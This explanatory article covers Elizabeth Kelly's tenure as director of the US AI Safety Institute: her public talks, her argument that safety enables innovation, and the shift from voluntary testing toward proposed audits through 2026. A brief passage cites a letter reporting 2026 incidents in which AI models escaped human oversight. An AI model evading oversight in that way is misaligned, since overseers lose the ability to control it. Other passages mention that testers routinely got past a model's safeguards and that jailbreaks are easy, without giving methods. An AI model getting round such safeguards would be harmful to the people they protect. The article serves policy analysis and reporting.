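# Elizabeth Kelly's interviews and public talks as director of the US AI Safety Institute

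## Who Elizabeth Kelly is and where she spoke

Elizabeth Kelly is an American lawyer and economic policy adviser who served as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, from February 2024 to February 2025. The Biden administration set up the institute to test advanced AI models and write safety guidance. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, and had no power to regulate. Much of the director's job was therefore persuasion, and Kelly did a good deal of it in public, at conferences, on podcasts and in press interviews.

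She came to the post from economic policy and business. Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), lists a law degree from Yale, a master's in comparative social policy from Oxford and a bachelor's from Duke. She worked in the Obama White House and later helped run United Income, a financial technology start-up. After Capital One Investing bought the company, she became a senior vice president there. She then served on President Biden's transition team before joining the White House National Economic Council, where she worked on financial regulation and technology policy.

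At the council she helped draft Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Kelly described the order in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She said part of it supported innovation, including through research money and talent. Another part, she said, covered the use of AI in areas such as lending and hiring, where regulators already had authority. The rest dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which became her institute's responsibility.

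It is somewhat unclear how much of the order was Kelly's work. The press release on her appointment, U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, credits her as a driving force behind its "domestic components" and names competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers. An administration official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning. But by Kelly's account, Conrad Stosz, who later became the institute's head of policy, was the mastermind of the sections on the government's own use of AI. TIME later called her "one of the lead drafters", which seems about right, and officials most clearly credit her with the economic side of the order.

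### The institute she led

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London in November 2023, while in Britain for the first global AI Safety Summit. Rob Reich, who joined its staff early on, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the main aim was to design and run the tests that AI companies had already accepted in voluntary commitments to the White House. The executive order does not name the institute, but Kelly told a live audience in August 2024 that the institute was "very much a creature of it", according to the transcript from Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for people who work on AI policy. The order gave the Commerce Department a list of duties, and the institute existed to carry out some of them.

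Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly director on February 7, 2024. Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's framework for managing AI risks, became chief technology officer. Kelly then hired staff from universities and AI laboratories. Her head of safety was Paul Christiano, whom she introduced to audiences as an inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. By August, about half of her team worked from San Francisco, near the companies whose models they hoped to test.

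Kelly usually said that the institute had three lines of work. Testing and guidance were on every version of her list, but the third item changed through the year. In March it was safety and security protocols, and the guidance she named was on AI-generated content. The third item was developing tools in June, research in a July talk at CSIS, and building a global "ecosystem" of AI safety in August. Testing meant examining models before their makers released them, and guidance meant advice that companies did not have to follow.

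The order placed one binding duty on industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times the amount used to train most models then on the market, had to tell the government that the model existed and report the results of their own safety tests. Those reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate part of the Commerce Department from Kelly's institute. The bureau had still not finished writing the rules when Kelly spoke at CSIS at the end of July.

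The institute relied on a consortium for outside expertise, and NIST announced its members in February 2024. Kelly put the membership at 280 in July and at more than 290 two weeks later. Members included AI developers, universities, civil society groups, labor unions, and firms in industries such as health care and finance. In July she said the consortium had just formed task forces on topics such as biosecurity and safeguards, the measures developers build in to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The members advised on draft guidance and tests, and Kelly hoped they would also adopt the results, since the institute could not order anyone to do so.

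### Her appearances as director

There is some record of at least sixteen of Kelly's public appearances. They cluster in the summer of 2024 because several deadlines fell on July 26, the 270th day after Biden signed the order. The institute published its first draft guidance that day, on preventing the deliberate misuse of highly capable models, and Kelly gave talks and interviews to explain it.

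- Undated, probably early 2024: a fireside chat for Salzburg Global, a seminar organization. Only an invitation survives, in which the organizers call her the "recently announced" director.
- March 2024: a panel at the opening of an AI lab at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. There is a press report with quotations, Nextgov's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024).
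- April 15: a session with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at Stanford. The agenda survives as Hoover Institution's *The Policy Challenge of AI Safety* (2024), along with a summary by the host, Hoover Institution (2024).
- May: the AI summit in Seoul. Her CSIS interviewer mentioned meeting her there, but no text of any remarks seems to survive.
- May 31: a video appearance at a Singapore technology conference. The speaker page, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), has only a biography and a session title.
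- June 26: a panel at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. There is a press report with quotations, Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024).
- July 26: the POLITICO Tech podcast. The episode page, POLITICO's *It’s a big deadline day for Biden’s AI executive order*, has a summary and no transcript.
- July 26: an edited interview with the podcast's host, Steven Overly, which POLITICO ran in a newsletter as *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly* (2024).
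- July 31: the CSIS interview with Gregory Allen. Full transcript and video.
- August 12: the Washington AI Network interview with Tammy Haddad, at a Johns Hopkins theater in Washington. There is a long transcript, and the recording is online as Washington AI Network's *Elizabeth Kelly, director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, on AI policy* (2024).
- September 5: TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), an edited interview.
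- October 29: a seminar at Stanford, in person only. The notice, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How AI Safety Enables Innovation* (2024), survives.
- October 31: a 26-minute podcast, EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, which survives as a recording with a short summary.
- November: a session on AI governance at the Fortune Global Forum. Fortune's *The Governance of AI* (2024), a video page dated November 13, has no transcript.
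- November 20–21: the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. An AP (2024) photo caption places her there on the first day, listening to speakers.
- December 10: the Reuters NEXT conference in New York. There is a press report with quotations, The Star's *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (2024).

No appearance from January 2025, her last full month in the job, has come to light.

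### How far the records can be trusted

The CSIS and Washington AI Network transcripts are the most useful sources on the list because readers can see what Kelly was asked and whether she answered. In August, BBC journalist Sumi Somaskanda asked her about guidance on faked political images and whether the information companies reported would include where they got their training data. Kelly spoke at some length about the images but didn't address the training data. An editor trimming for space would probably have cut the second question, and readers wouldn't have known that she left it unanswered.

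Both hosts were friendly, however. Haddad had the audience award the institute an A plus for meeting its deadlines, and when Kelly argued that safety helps innovation, Allen replied that he "couldn't agree more". These are full records, but Kelly was under rather little pressure, and most of the harder questions came from the audience. The transcripts also contain errors. In the CSIS transcript, she appears to hope that citizens will be "competent in the safety" of AI models, where she surely said "confident". The August transcript has "donor of AI profile" in place of the generative AI profile, a NIST guidance document. The recordings are more reliable where exact wording matters.

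Edited interviews have a different weakness, which the best-known one, in TIME, illustrates. It accompanied Kelly's place on the 2024 TIME100 AI, the magazine's list of the hundred people it considers most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME's editors choose the names, and Tabassi had been on the 2023 list. According to NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024), the magazine recognized Kelly for leading the institute, for her pivotal part in the administration's technology policy and for her work on the executive order. These reasons concern her position and earlier drafting work. They could hardly concern test results, because three weeks earlier she was still negotiating the agreements that would let her staff begin testing.

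The interview consists of five questions from Tharin Pillay, an editorial fellow at the magazine, with a note that TIME condensed and edited it for clarity. The last question was how a Trump presidency would affect the institute. Kelly's printed answer begins with her view that the science of AI safety is bipartisan. When a POLITICO reporter raised the same subject on August 12, she first gave what she called the "usual caveat", that as a federal employee she could not comment on candidates or campaigns. She may have left the caveat out for TIME, or an editor may have cut it as unnecessary. We can't tell which from the published text, and the difference affects how freely she seems to be speaking.

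Press reports need even more caution, especially where they paraphrase. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the April conference, Kelly said her agency would eventually test all AI applications before their release to the public. That would have been an enormous undertaking, and it conflicts with what she said everywhere else. At CSIS, she limited the institute's scope to frontier models and left older uses of AI, such as software for lending decisions, to existing regulators. The writer most likely exaggerated a remark about pre-deployment testing of the most advanced models. Direct quotations can also be wrong. Washington Technology quotes her as listing the "interoperability of AI models" among the institute's research questions, but she probably said "interpretability", the study of how a model works inside. That would fit the open questions she listed at CSIS a month later.

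Some of this is easier to check because Kelly repeated herself. Her claim that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation appears in almost the same words in the June press report, both edited interviews and both long transcripts, so there is little doubt that the editors got it right. A remark that appears in only one press report lacks that corroboration. The event notices are weaker evidence still, because they show only that organizers expected her to speak on a given subject.

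Both long transcripts date from before the institute had a testing agreement with any company, and in them Kelly describes what she expects to do. By the end of October she was discussing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, but the sources for those later months are recordings, notices, a photo caption and one conference report.

### Departure and next post

Kelly left on February 5, 2025, two days short of a year after her appointment. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported it the same day. Donald Trump had taken office on January 20 and had already revoked the executive order that gave the institute its tasks. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) noted that his administration's plans for the institute were unclear. Kelly wrote that she was confident the institute's "future is bright".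 In June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

She later joined Anthropic. The strongest evidence is her signed commentary in Fortune on December 2, 2025, *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025), which identifies her as the company's Head of Beneficial Deployments and describes its work with charities such as the Epilepsy Foundation and the International Rescue Committee. She does not say when she started. According to Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, her team works on global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education, and gives partner organizations free or discounted access to the company's AI. This work differs from testing models for dangerous abilities, but Anthropic was one of the two companies that had agreed to let her institute test its models before release. Readers may want to keep this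 connection in mind when she speaks, as director, of AI companies as partners.

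## What she meant by safety and why she said it helps innovation

Kelly tended to define AI safety by listing risks. When TIME asked what the term meant to her, she said the institute took "a really broad view". She listed the harms AI was already causing through invasions of privacy and synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound, video or text), as well as risks to national security and public safety. In other interviews that summer, she added bias, discrimination, and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented to the present harms. She also said her main worry about the future was that a model might help someone mount a more dangerous cyberattack or develop a biological or chemical weapon.

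The institute's work was narrower than Kelly's definition of safety, which included bias and privacy. Those don't seem to have been a priority for testing. On a slide from June 2024, Kelly described testing as having an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". In August she told Washington AI Network that her staff could take on a broader range of harms with more money. The test results the institute shared with its British counterpart in November covered a model's biological and cyber abilities, its software skills and its safeguards.

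The difference mattered more after she left. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Experts told Axios that a narrow definition of safety might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*).

### The risk she left out

Many AI researchers fear that people could lose control of a very capable system, and some think this could end in human extinction. Kelly mentioned neither possibility in her two long transcripts. She used the word "existential" once, in August. Writers on AI usually keep it for threats to humanity's survival, but Kelly applied it to "the things that are existential for people on a daily basis" and gave sexual abuse imagery as her example. She may have been making a point about priorities, or just speaking loosely on stage.

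Later that evening Chuck Ng, an entrepreneur and investor in the audience, asked how AI systems would stay in line with human values as they became more autonomous, and how to prepare for systems that surpass human intelligence. Kelly repeated her list of present and emerging risks but didn't answer the part about human values. She said AI was moving so quickly that it was "hard to say this is going to go one way or the other", and that the government's job was to keep up so that it could respond.

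Raimondo, the commerce secretary and Kelly's boss, was blunter at the San Francisco meeting of safety institutes in November 2024. In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she noted that some experts feared AI could "go off the rails and lead to our extinction". *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) quotes her as raising "the possibility of human extinction" on the day and asking why anyone would allow it. TIME reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a panel at the same event that "loss of control" was a serious concern. So the subject was not off limits, at least by then. Kelly was asking Congress for money and companies for access to their models, which may have made her more careful. Her silence also affects her main argument, because that argument works best for risks that customers can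 notice and react to.

### The chain from safety to innovation

Kelly told TIME that "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation". She used this line more than once in the August interview alone. Raimondo's prepared version in San Francisco was "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation", and on stage she called this a "virtuous cycle".

The idea is older than the institute. Russell Vought, the White House budget director in the first Trump administration, put most of it in writing in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). He told federal agencies that the continued adoption of AI would depend significantly on public trust, and that regulation that reduced accidents could increase trust and so support the industries that AI powers. There is no evidence that Kelly took the argument from his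 memo.

Biden's officials arrived at this chain of reasoning gradually. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, spoke only of managing AI's risks in order to "maximize its potential". NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, from February 2024, doesn't include the reasoning either. On May 21, 2024, the institute published its strategic vision, which rested on the two principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. A U.S. Department of Commerce release that day included a statement from Raimondo with the short form, "Safety fosters innovation".

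Three weeks later, on June 11, Kelly's slides gave the full chain of reasoning under the heading "Our belief": "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." The slides are in the same file as Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). Raimondo's November version opens with the same words. The general idea that safety and innovation go together was probably Raimondo's, since Kelly credited her with it more than once. The step-by-step version looks like the institute's own, though a speechwriter could have given both women the line.

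### What the argument assumes

For safety to produce trust, people have to be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Kelly's answer was to have developers publish what they had tested and which safeguards they had put in place, as the institute asked them to do in its draft guidance. When Allen, her interviewer at CSIS, imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading the guidance and asking Google or Microsoft to prove that they followed it, Kelly replied, "Exactly." But she could not offer official certification. When a new government recruit asked in August whether a model might one day carry a label certifying it as unbiased, Kelly answered that the institute was a voluntary body and not a regulator.

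Kelly didn't think the available safety measures worked very well, which is a bigger problem for her argument. When Overly asked her to name an overhyped technology, she chose the tools that are supposed to make AI safe. She said that jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards, were "too easy" and that users could easily remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated content. In December she said officials struggled to recommend safeguards because "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't", according to Insurance Journal. If government scientists couldn't tell which safeguards worked, a bank or a parent had little chance of doing so, and any trust they felt must have had another basis.

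The link from trust to adoption assumes that worry about safety holds buyers back. Allen offered an analogy, which he admitted was imperfect, that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. The comparison fits some AI risks, since a hospital will avoid software that misreads scans. But the car's buyer bears the risk of fire, while many of the harms on Kelly's list fall on other people. A chatbot that would help a stranger plan a cyberattack is no worse at drafting emails, so its users have little reason to leave.

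Kelly explained the last link, from adoption to innovation, the least. It is plausible enough, since customers bring in revenue and find new uses, but she usually moved straight to the benefits she hoped for, such as new drugs, earlier detection of illness, individualized education and carbon capture. "Innovation" can mean these benefits or a more powerful model, and Kelly rarely separated the two. She recommended that Overly read *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and took from it that progress is never automatic and that people have to steer it. If that is right, wider adoption alone won't bring the benefits she listed.

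### One serious failure

Her other argument depended less on the public. She told CSIS that if something went wrong, it could be "one of the biggest blockers to innovation". She repeated the argument in August, when Tammy Haddad suggested that the institute was both the industry's partner and its watchdog. Kelly said she "wouldn't quite put it that way", because everyone had an interest in avoiding a failure that would impede innovation.

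This argument doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, because a disaster only has to frighten customers or provoke lawmakers. Raimondo made the point about lawmakers in San Francisco when she said that safety work reduced the risk of "overly burdensome regulation". This is the better of the two arguments, and it gives government a reason to get involved, because a failure at one company could damage all of them, so each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Kelly didn't make that point, even when Allen asked her why industry, with its own incentive to be safe, needed government help. She replied that the stakes were high, that federal agencies knew more about national security, and that the laboratories were all producing different standards.

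Kelly cited aviation as a precedent. She told Allen that the United States had led on airplane safety "in order to fuel innovation" and that other countries had adopted its requirements. She immediately added that her institute issued guidance, not requirements. This is a large difference, because an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe plane.

### Those who wanted to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". One of its questions, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" That May, several hundred well-known figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

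A supporter of the letter could accept Kelly's chain for ordinary products and still reject her conclusion. When a car catches fire, buyers stay away and the manufacturer fixes the fault. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might not get a second attempt, so public distrust afterwards would be useless. Safety research also takes time. If the innovation at the end of Kelly's chain means more capable models, researchers would have new dangers to study and could fall further behind.

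Allen raised the letter with Kelly at CSIS and asked what she would say to people who think being safe means slowing down AI research or adoption. Kelly answered with the chain, said "we don't see these two things at odds", and called for more resources so that safety could keep pace with development. She also said that spending on AI safety was a fraction of spending on AI development, and that even developers couldn't always explain their models' outputs, so she agreed with much of the letter's diagnosis. The only remedy she considered was speeding up safety work, and she didn't say what should happen if the money didn't come.

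Raimondo conceded more. She denied wanting to slow innovation, but she urged developers to work "at a pace that works for all humanity" and said a system should not go on sale if governments can't certify it as safe. Three weeks later, Kelly spoke about not knowing which safeguards work, so a government that applied Raimondo's rule literally would have held back many models.

### Those who thought safety was the obstacle

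Donald Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, raised the opposite objection. Trump's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". On February 11, 2025, six days after Kelly left, Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He mainly criticized Europe, and Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry.

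The case for this view is that caution can also harm people. Raimondo herself said that finding cures for cancer even one year sooner could save millions of lives, and by the same reasoning a year's delay could lead to millions of deaths. Supporters such as the R Street Institute, which published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, call their alternative permissionless innovation, meaning that people should be free to build and sell new technology without asking for approval first. They might also doubt that voluntary guidance will stay voluntary, since Kelly told Allen that more countries were going to legislate on AI and that it would be good to have some consensus on what the rules should look like.

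Much of this criticism does not apply to Kelly's institute, though. She had no power to regulate anyone. O'Brien and Ortutay found that industry groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were mostly pleased with the Commerce Department's approach, and that Trump had not made clear what he disliked about the order. Vance also granted that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

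His colleagues also kept part of Kelly's argument. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which directs agencies to stop using a high-impact AI system if they can't properly mitigate its risks. Officials in both administrations have thus linked public trust with the spread of AI, though they disagree about how much caution it takes to earn that trust.

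### Use, trust and failure

The growth of AI use is the evidence hardest to reconcile with Kelly's argument that safety helps innovation. She told the August audience that nobody had predicted ChatGPT would become "the fastest growing consumer product of all time". That growth began in late 2022, a year before the government announced her institute, and continued while safeguards were weak. In November 2024 the American and British institutes found that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards of a leading Anthropic model, according to TIME. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

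A count of users doesn't measure trust, so these figures can't show which part of the chain failed. People may have trusted chatbots with poor safeguards, which would mean trust doesn't depend much on safety, or used chatbots without trusting them, which would mean adoption doesn't depend much on trust. Kelly's argument could still hold, though. The testers were checking whether a model would help with harmful requests, while most users probably care more about whether it gives them a decent answer, so they may have judged it safe enough for their own purposes. Trust may also matter more to a hospital or a bank than to someone who wants help with a letter, and we can't infer much about hospitals and banks from OpenAI's total.

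The link from adoption to innovation has better support. O'Brien and Ortutay write that ChatGPT's debut helped start a boom in AI businesses and that it brought public worry as well as fascination.

Her warning about failures also has some support from self-driving cars. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, saying it had to rebuild public trust, and at the end of 2024 General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business. The accident did great damage to Cruise, and a regulator acted before customers had much chance to. But Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its cars running and later expanded to more cities, so the accident didn't hold back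 the whole field.

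## Her case for voluntary testing while the science was unsettled

No AI developer needed a permit from Kelly's institute, whereas Cruise needed state permits to run its driverless cars, so California could stop them. Kelly thought the lack of a permit requirement suited a field that was changing so quickly, and she gave her reasons most fully at CSIS.

Kelly said companies were "eager to work with us" because they wanted to avoid a serious failure. The government could offer them knowledge they lacked. Defense and intelligence agencies understood cyberattacks, while the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had expertise in biological risks. An AI company can hire excellent programmers but can't easily learn what a hostile state's hackers are working on. She wanted her staff to collect this expertise and build it into their tests.

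Allen asked why such a small body should also do fundamental research, which he associated with the National Science Foundation. Kelly agreed that the combination was unusual for a government body, but said the research was needed because even developers couldn't explain some of their models' outputs, and nobody was sure which safeguards worked best. Under her plan, researchers would look for better ways to measure a dangerous ability, testers would try them on new models, and the results would shape the advice to developers. She said NIST had already worked this way on its framework for managing AI risks.

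Her main reason for avoiding regulation was speed. Frontier models were "so new and so dynamic", she told Allen, that the institute had to be nimble, and this was "why we're not a regulatory organization". Kelly expected to revise her guidance often because "what is true now may not be true in six months". She presented this as a choice, though it was partly a legal limit, since a president can't create a licensing power by executive order. Even the reporting duty in Biden's executive order had to rest on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. But she had a point about speed, since the Bureau of Industry and Security, which did have power to make rules, was still working on the reporting requirements nine months after Biden signed the order.

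Kelly was reluctant to accept Haddad's description of the institute as both partner and watchdog. But that same evening she told the Washington AI Network audience that the institute had to help create a wider group of people, including outside researchers and the companies' own evaluators, who would "hold companies to account". She also praised a Stanford project that ranks developers by how much they disclose. So she did want watchdogs, but she expected many of them to work outside government. However, outside researchers depend on what a company chooses to show them, and the company's own evaluators rely on it for their pay.

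### The draft guidance on misuse

The institute's first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, set out seven objectives and 21 practices. A dual-use foundation model is a highly capable general model that can be used for harmful as well as useful purposes. Kelly's example was coding, where a skill that saves a programmer time could also help an attacker.

The advice covered a model from training through public use. Developers were to work out how someone might misuse the model, measure those risks and put safeguards in place. After release, they were to give outsiders a way to report incidents. They were also asked to publish their tests and safeguards, which Kelly said went beyond what most major companies were doing. The executive order separately required reports, which the government would keep confidential.

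Kelly hoped that some of the pressure to follow this advice would come from customers. She mentioned that the US government might buy these systems itself and could ask developers the same questions. A large buyer can insist on answers without a new law, though a developer that doesn't want the contract can ignore the questions.

### Computation or capabilities

The executive order's reporting duty, with its threshold of 10^26 training operations, was aimed at the next generation of models.

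Before training a model, a company can estimate how many operations the training will need, so it can know whether it will have to report. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25, just under the reporting threshold.

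The amount of computation used to train a model only roughly indicates what it can do. Kelly said that some smaller, more efficient models were beating larger ones on scientific tests, and she named Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o as models that were improving in this way. If a developer could get the same abilities with a tenth of the computation, a model that would once have needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25, and the developer would not have to report it. Kelly said her staff would therefore look for any model with a substantial increase in capabilities, whatever its size.

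Her approach was probably better for choosing what to test, but it is harder to write into law. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and a company can dispute a test result more easily than a count of the operations used in training. Two measures from 2026 reflect this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a House bill that would impose duties on developers and that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump's order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme that uses classified tests to select models by their cyber capabilities.

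### The first agreements and the first joint test

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelly called them "just the start". According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for the institute's staff to receive major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest ways both companies could make their models safer.

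The agreements were also fewer than she had suggested. On August 12 she had told Washington AI Network that the institute was putting agreements in place with "all the leading labs", naming Meta along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not in the August announcement or among the next companies to sign, in 2026, and the voluntary system did not require companies to explain why they stayed out.

That November, the American and British testers got around the safeguards on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This joint test came closer to what Kelly had promised than anything else during her time as director. Anthropic had opened its model to two governments, and the public learned about a weakness, which must have been unwelcome to the company, but neither institute could order Anthropic to fix it.

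### "Which ones work and which ones don't"

Three weeks later, at the Reuters NEXT conference, Kelly admitted that officials didn't know which safeguards worked. The Star reported that watermarks were also a problem for her, because people could tamper with them too easily for officials to devise guidance for industry. In July she had told CSIS that guidance on best practices for synthetic content would come out later that year.

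One could read this as support for her voluntary approach, since advice is easier to withdraw than a rule. If a regulator had required a particular safeguard in 2024, companies might have spent years installing something that didn't work, and customers might have trusted those companies because of it.

Her remark is a reason to be careful about requiring particular safeguards, but a much weaker reason to keep testing voluntary. A law can require a company to hand over a model for testing, publish the results and report accidents without assuming that any safeguard works. Biden's order had already made some reporting compulsory on that basis. Her remark also weakens voluntary assurances, because a developer may sincerely say that its safeguards are adequate and still be wrong, so someone outside the company has to check.

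### The case for compulsory testing

Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing at the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, although his company, Anthropic, had already agreed to voluntary testing. A company that gives testers time before a release may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so it has good reason to want the same rule for everyone. A large company can also afford to comply more easily than a small one, which is a reason for some caution about such calls.

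Raimondo's rule of no sale without certification goes further than compulsory testing, which requires only that developers give examiners access to their models. Certification also requires an official who can refuse a release and a pass mark, which is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Kelly's doubts about the science are a strong argument against certification in 2024 but a much weaker one against compulsory access.

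By 2026 the critics had more evidence. That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organizations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They make a strong case that somebody other than the developers should decide what gets tested, but they don't address Kelly's problem that the testers themselves might not know what to recommend.

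### Too much government, or too little distance

Others doubt that government needs to test models at all. Developers already have a commercial reason to find faults, as Allen reminded Kelly, and they can pay outside specialists to look for them. Government involvement also takes time, and voluntary checks can turn into mandatory approval. Trump's June 2026 order rules this out by specifying that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

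But later testing supports Kelly's answer about security expertise. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do. Experts from across government take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. A private testing firm would struggle to reproduce all of that. Companies may also be willing to share such models partly because the testers couldn't punish them, although a regulator with the right powers could demand access.

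Another objection is that the testers are too close to the companies. Kelly hired from AI laboratories, AI developers sat in her consortium, and she later went to work for Anthropic. None of this shows that her staff softened a result, and the published finding on Claude's safeguards suggests that they didn't. The duties of the institute's successor are more awkward to combine. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government, and gives it the tasks of evaluating industry's models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An official who finds a serious fault in an American model could be giving foreign regulators a reason to act.

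### Testing under the Trump administration

The testing continued under Trump. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers had expected the institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, to turn from safety to speeding up AI. CAISI still published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

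On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two agreements from Kelly's time to fit the new administration's priorities. By then, according to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. This count, the latest available, is good evidence that companies will cooperate without a legal duty. But we can't tell from it how many different models the center examined, how many important ones it missed, or whether any developer changed a model because of what the testers found.

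Trump's June order went further, telling officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. In Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money.

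Secrecy was the bigger departure from Kelly's model. The White House finished the framework on August 3, but Wang (2026) found in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In September, Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hadn't said how it would check compliance.

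When a POLITICO reporter asked Kelly in August 2024 how the government's collection of information from AI companies would survive a change of president, she said in part that the public should have information too, so that outside researchers could do their own checking. Without published test results, customers and researchers have to rely on what the companies tell them, and much of her case for doing without regulation no longer applies.

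### Moves towards compulsory audits

Congress has meanwhile moved towards mandatory rules. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. OpenAI has backed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support makes it harder to argue that mandatory rules would end cooperation between developers and government.

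By September, senators were considering giving the government stronger powers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but the draft would override state AI laws. That would be a serious drawback for supporters of the ARI letter, who want states to remain free to go beyond the federal rules.

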